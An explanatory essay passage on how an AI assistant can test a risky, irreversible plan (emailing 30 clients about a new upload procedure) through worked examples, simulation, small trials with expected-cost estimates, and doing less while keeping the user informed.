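The quickest way to start is with a worked example. The assistant could show the user the email to one client and every step that would follow. The client would choose a password, upload an invoice and receive a confirmation, and the user would get a notification. She might realize at once that she doesn't want notifications from 30 clients. If reading the example took three minutes and had a 50 percent chance of revealing a bad plan, it would save an average of 120 minutes. But the example can't show her how patient her clients will be.

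Simulation can test other parts of the plan without contacting anyone. The assistant could create an imaginary client, upload a file and check whether that client can see anyone else's documents. This would be a good way to find a wrong permission. A language model could also play the clients, but its reactions might be unrealistic. Human judges agreed with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer to a factual question. Predicting whether a long-standing client will resent a new procedure is probably harder.

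A smaller trial can provide real reactions. The assistant could email two clients first, with the user's permission. If the plan is a bad one, she will spend 40 minutes on the phone with them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that their reactions reveal the problem before she contacts the other 28. The expected cost is then

$$0.4 \times (40 + 0.2 \times 560) = 60.8$$

minutes, about a quarter of the cost of emailing everyone at once. She should choose clients who differ in ways that matter, since two who are comfortable with computers might have no trouble with a procedure that baffles the rest. Some actions can't be divided like this. An assistant can't delete part of a company's only backup to see whether anyone misses it, and one leaked fee list may do as much harm as several.

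If none of these methods makes the risk acceptable, the assistant can skip the irreversible step and still do something useful. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. Here the assistant could set up the upload folders and write the emails without sending them. It should tell the user that the emails are unsent, because she might otherwise assume that her clients had received them.

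Asking her to press "send" herself doesn't solve the problem if she still can't judge the plan. It leaves the decision to the person responsible for it, which matters, but her approval gives the assistant little new evidence that the plan is good.

Declining can also close off options. Anthropic's constitution says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. For example, if the email address that clients now use will stop working on Friday, leaving the emails unsent could lead to lost documents. The assistant might look for a way to postpone the choice, such as paying to keep the old address open for another month. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, that month is worth paying for if the user can spend it finding out how well the new procedure works for two clients.
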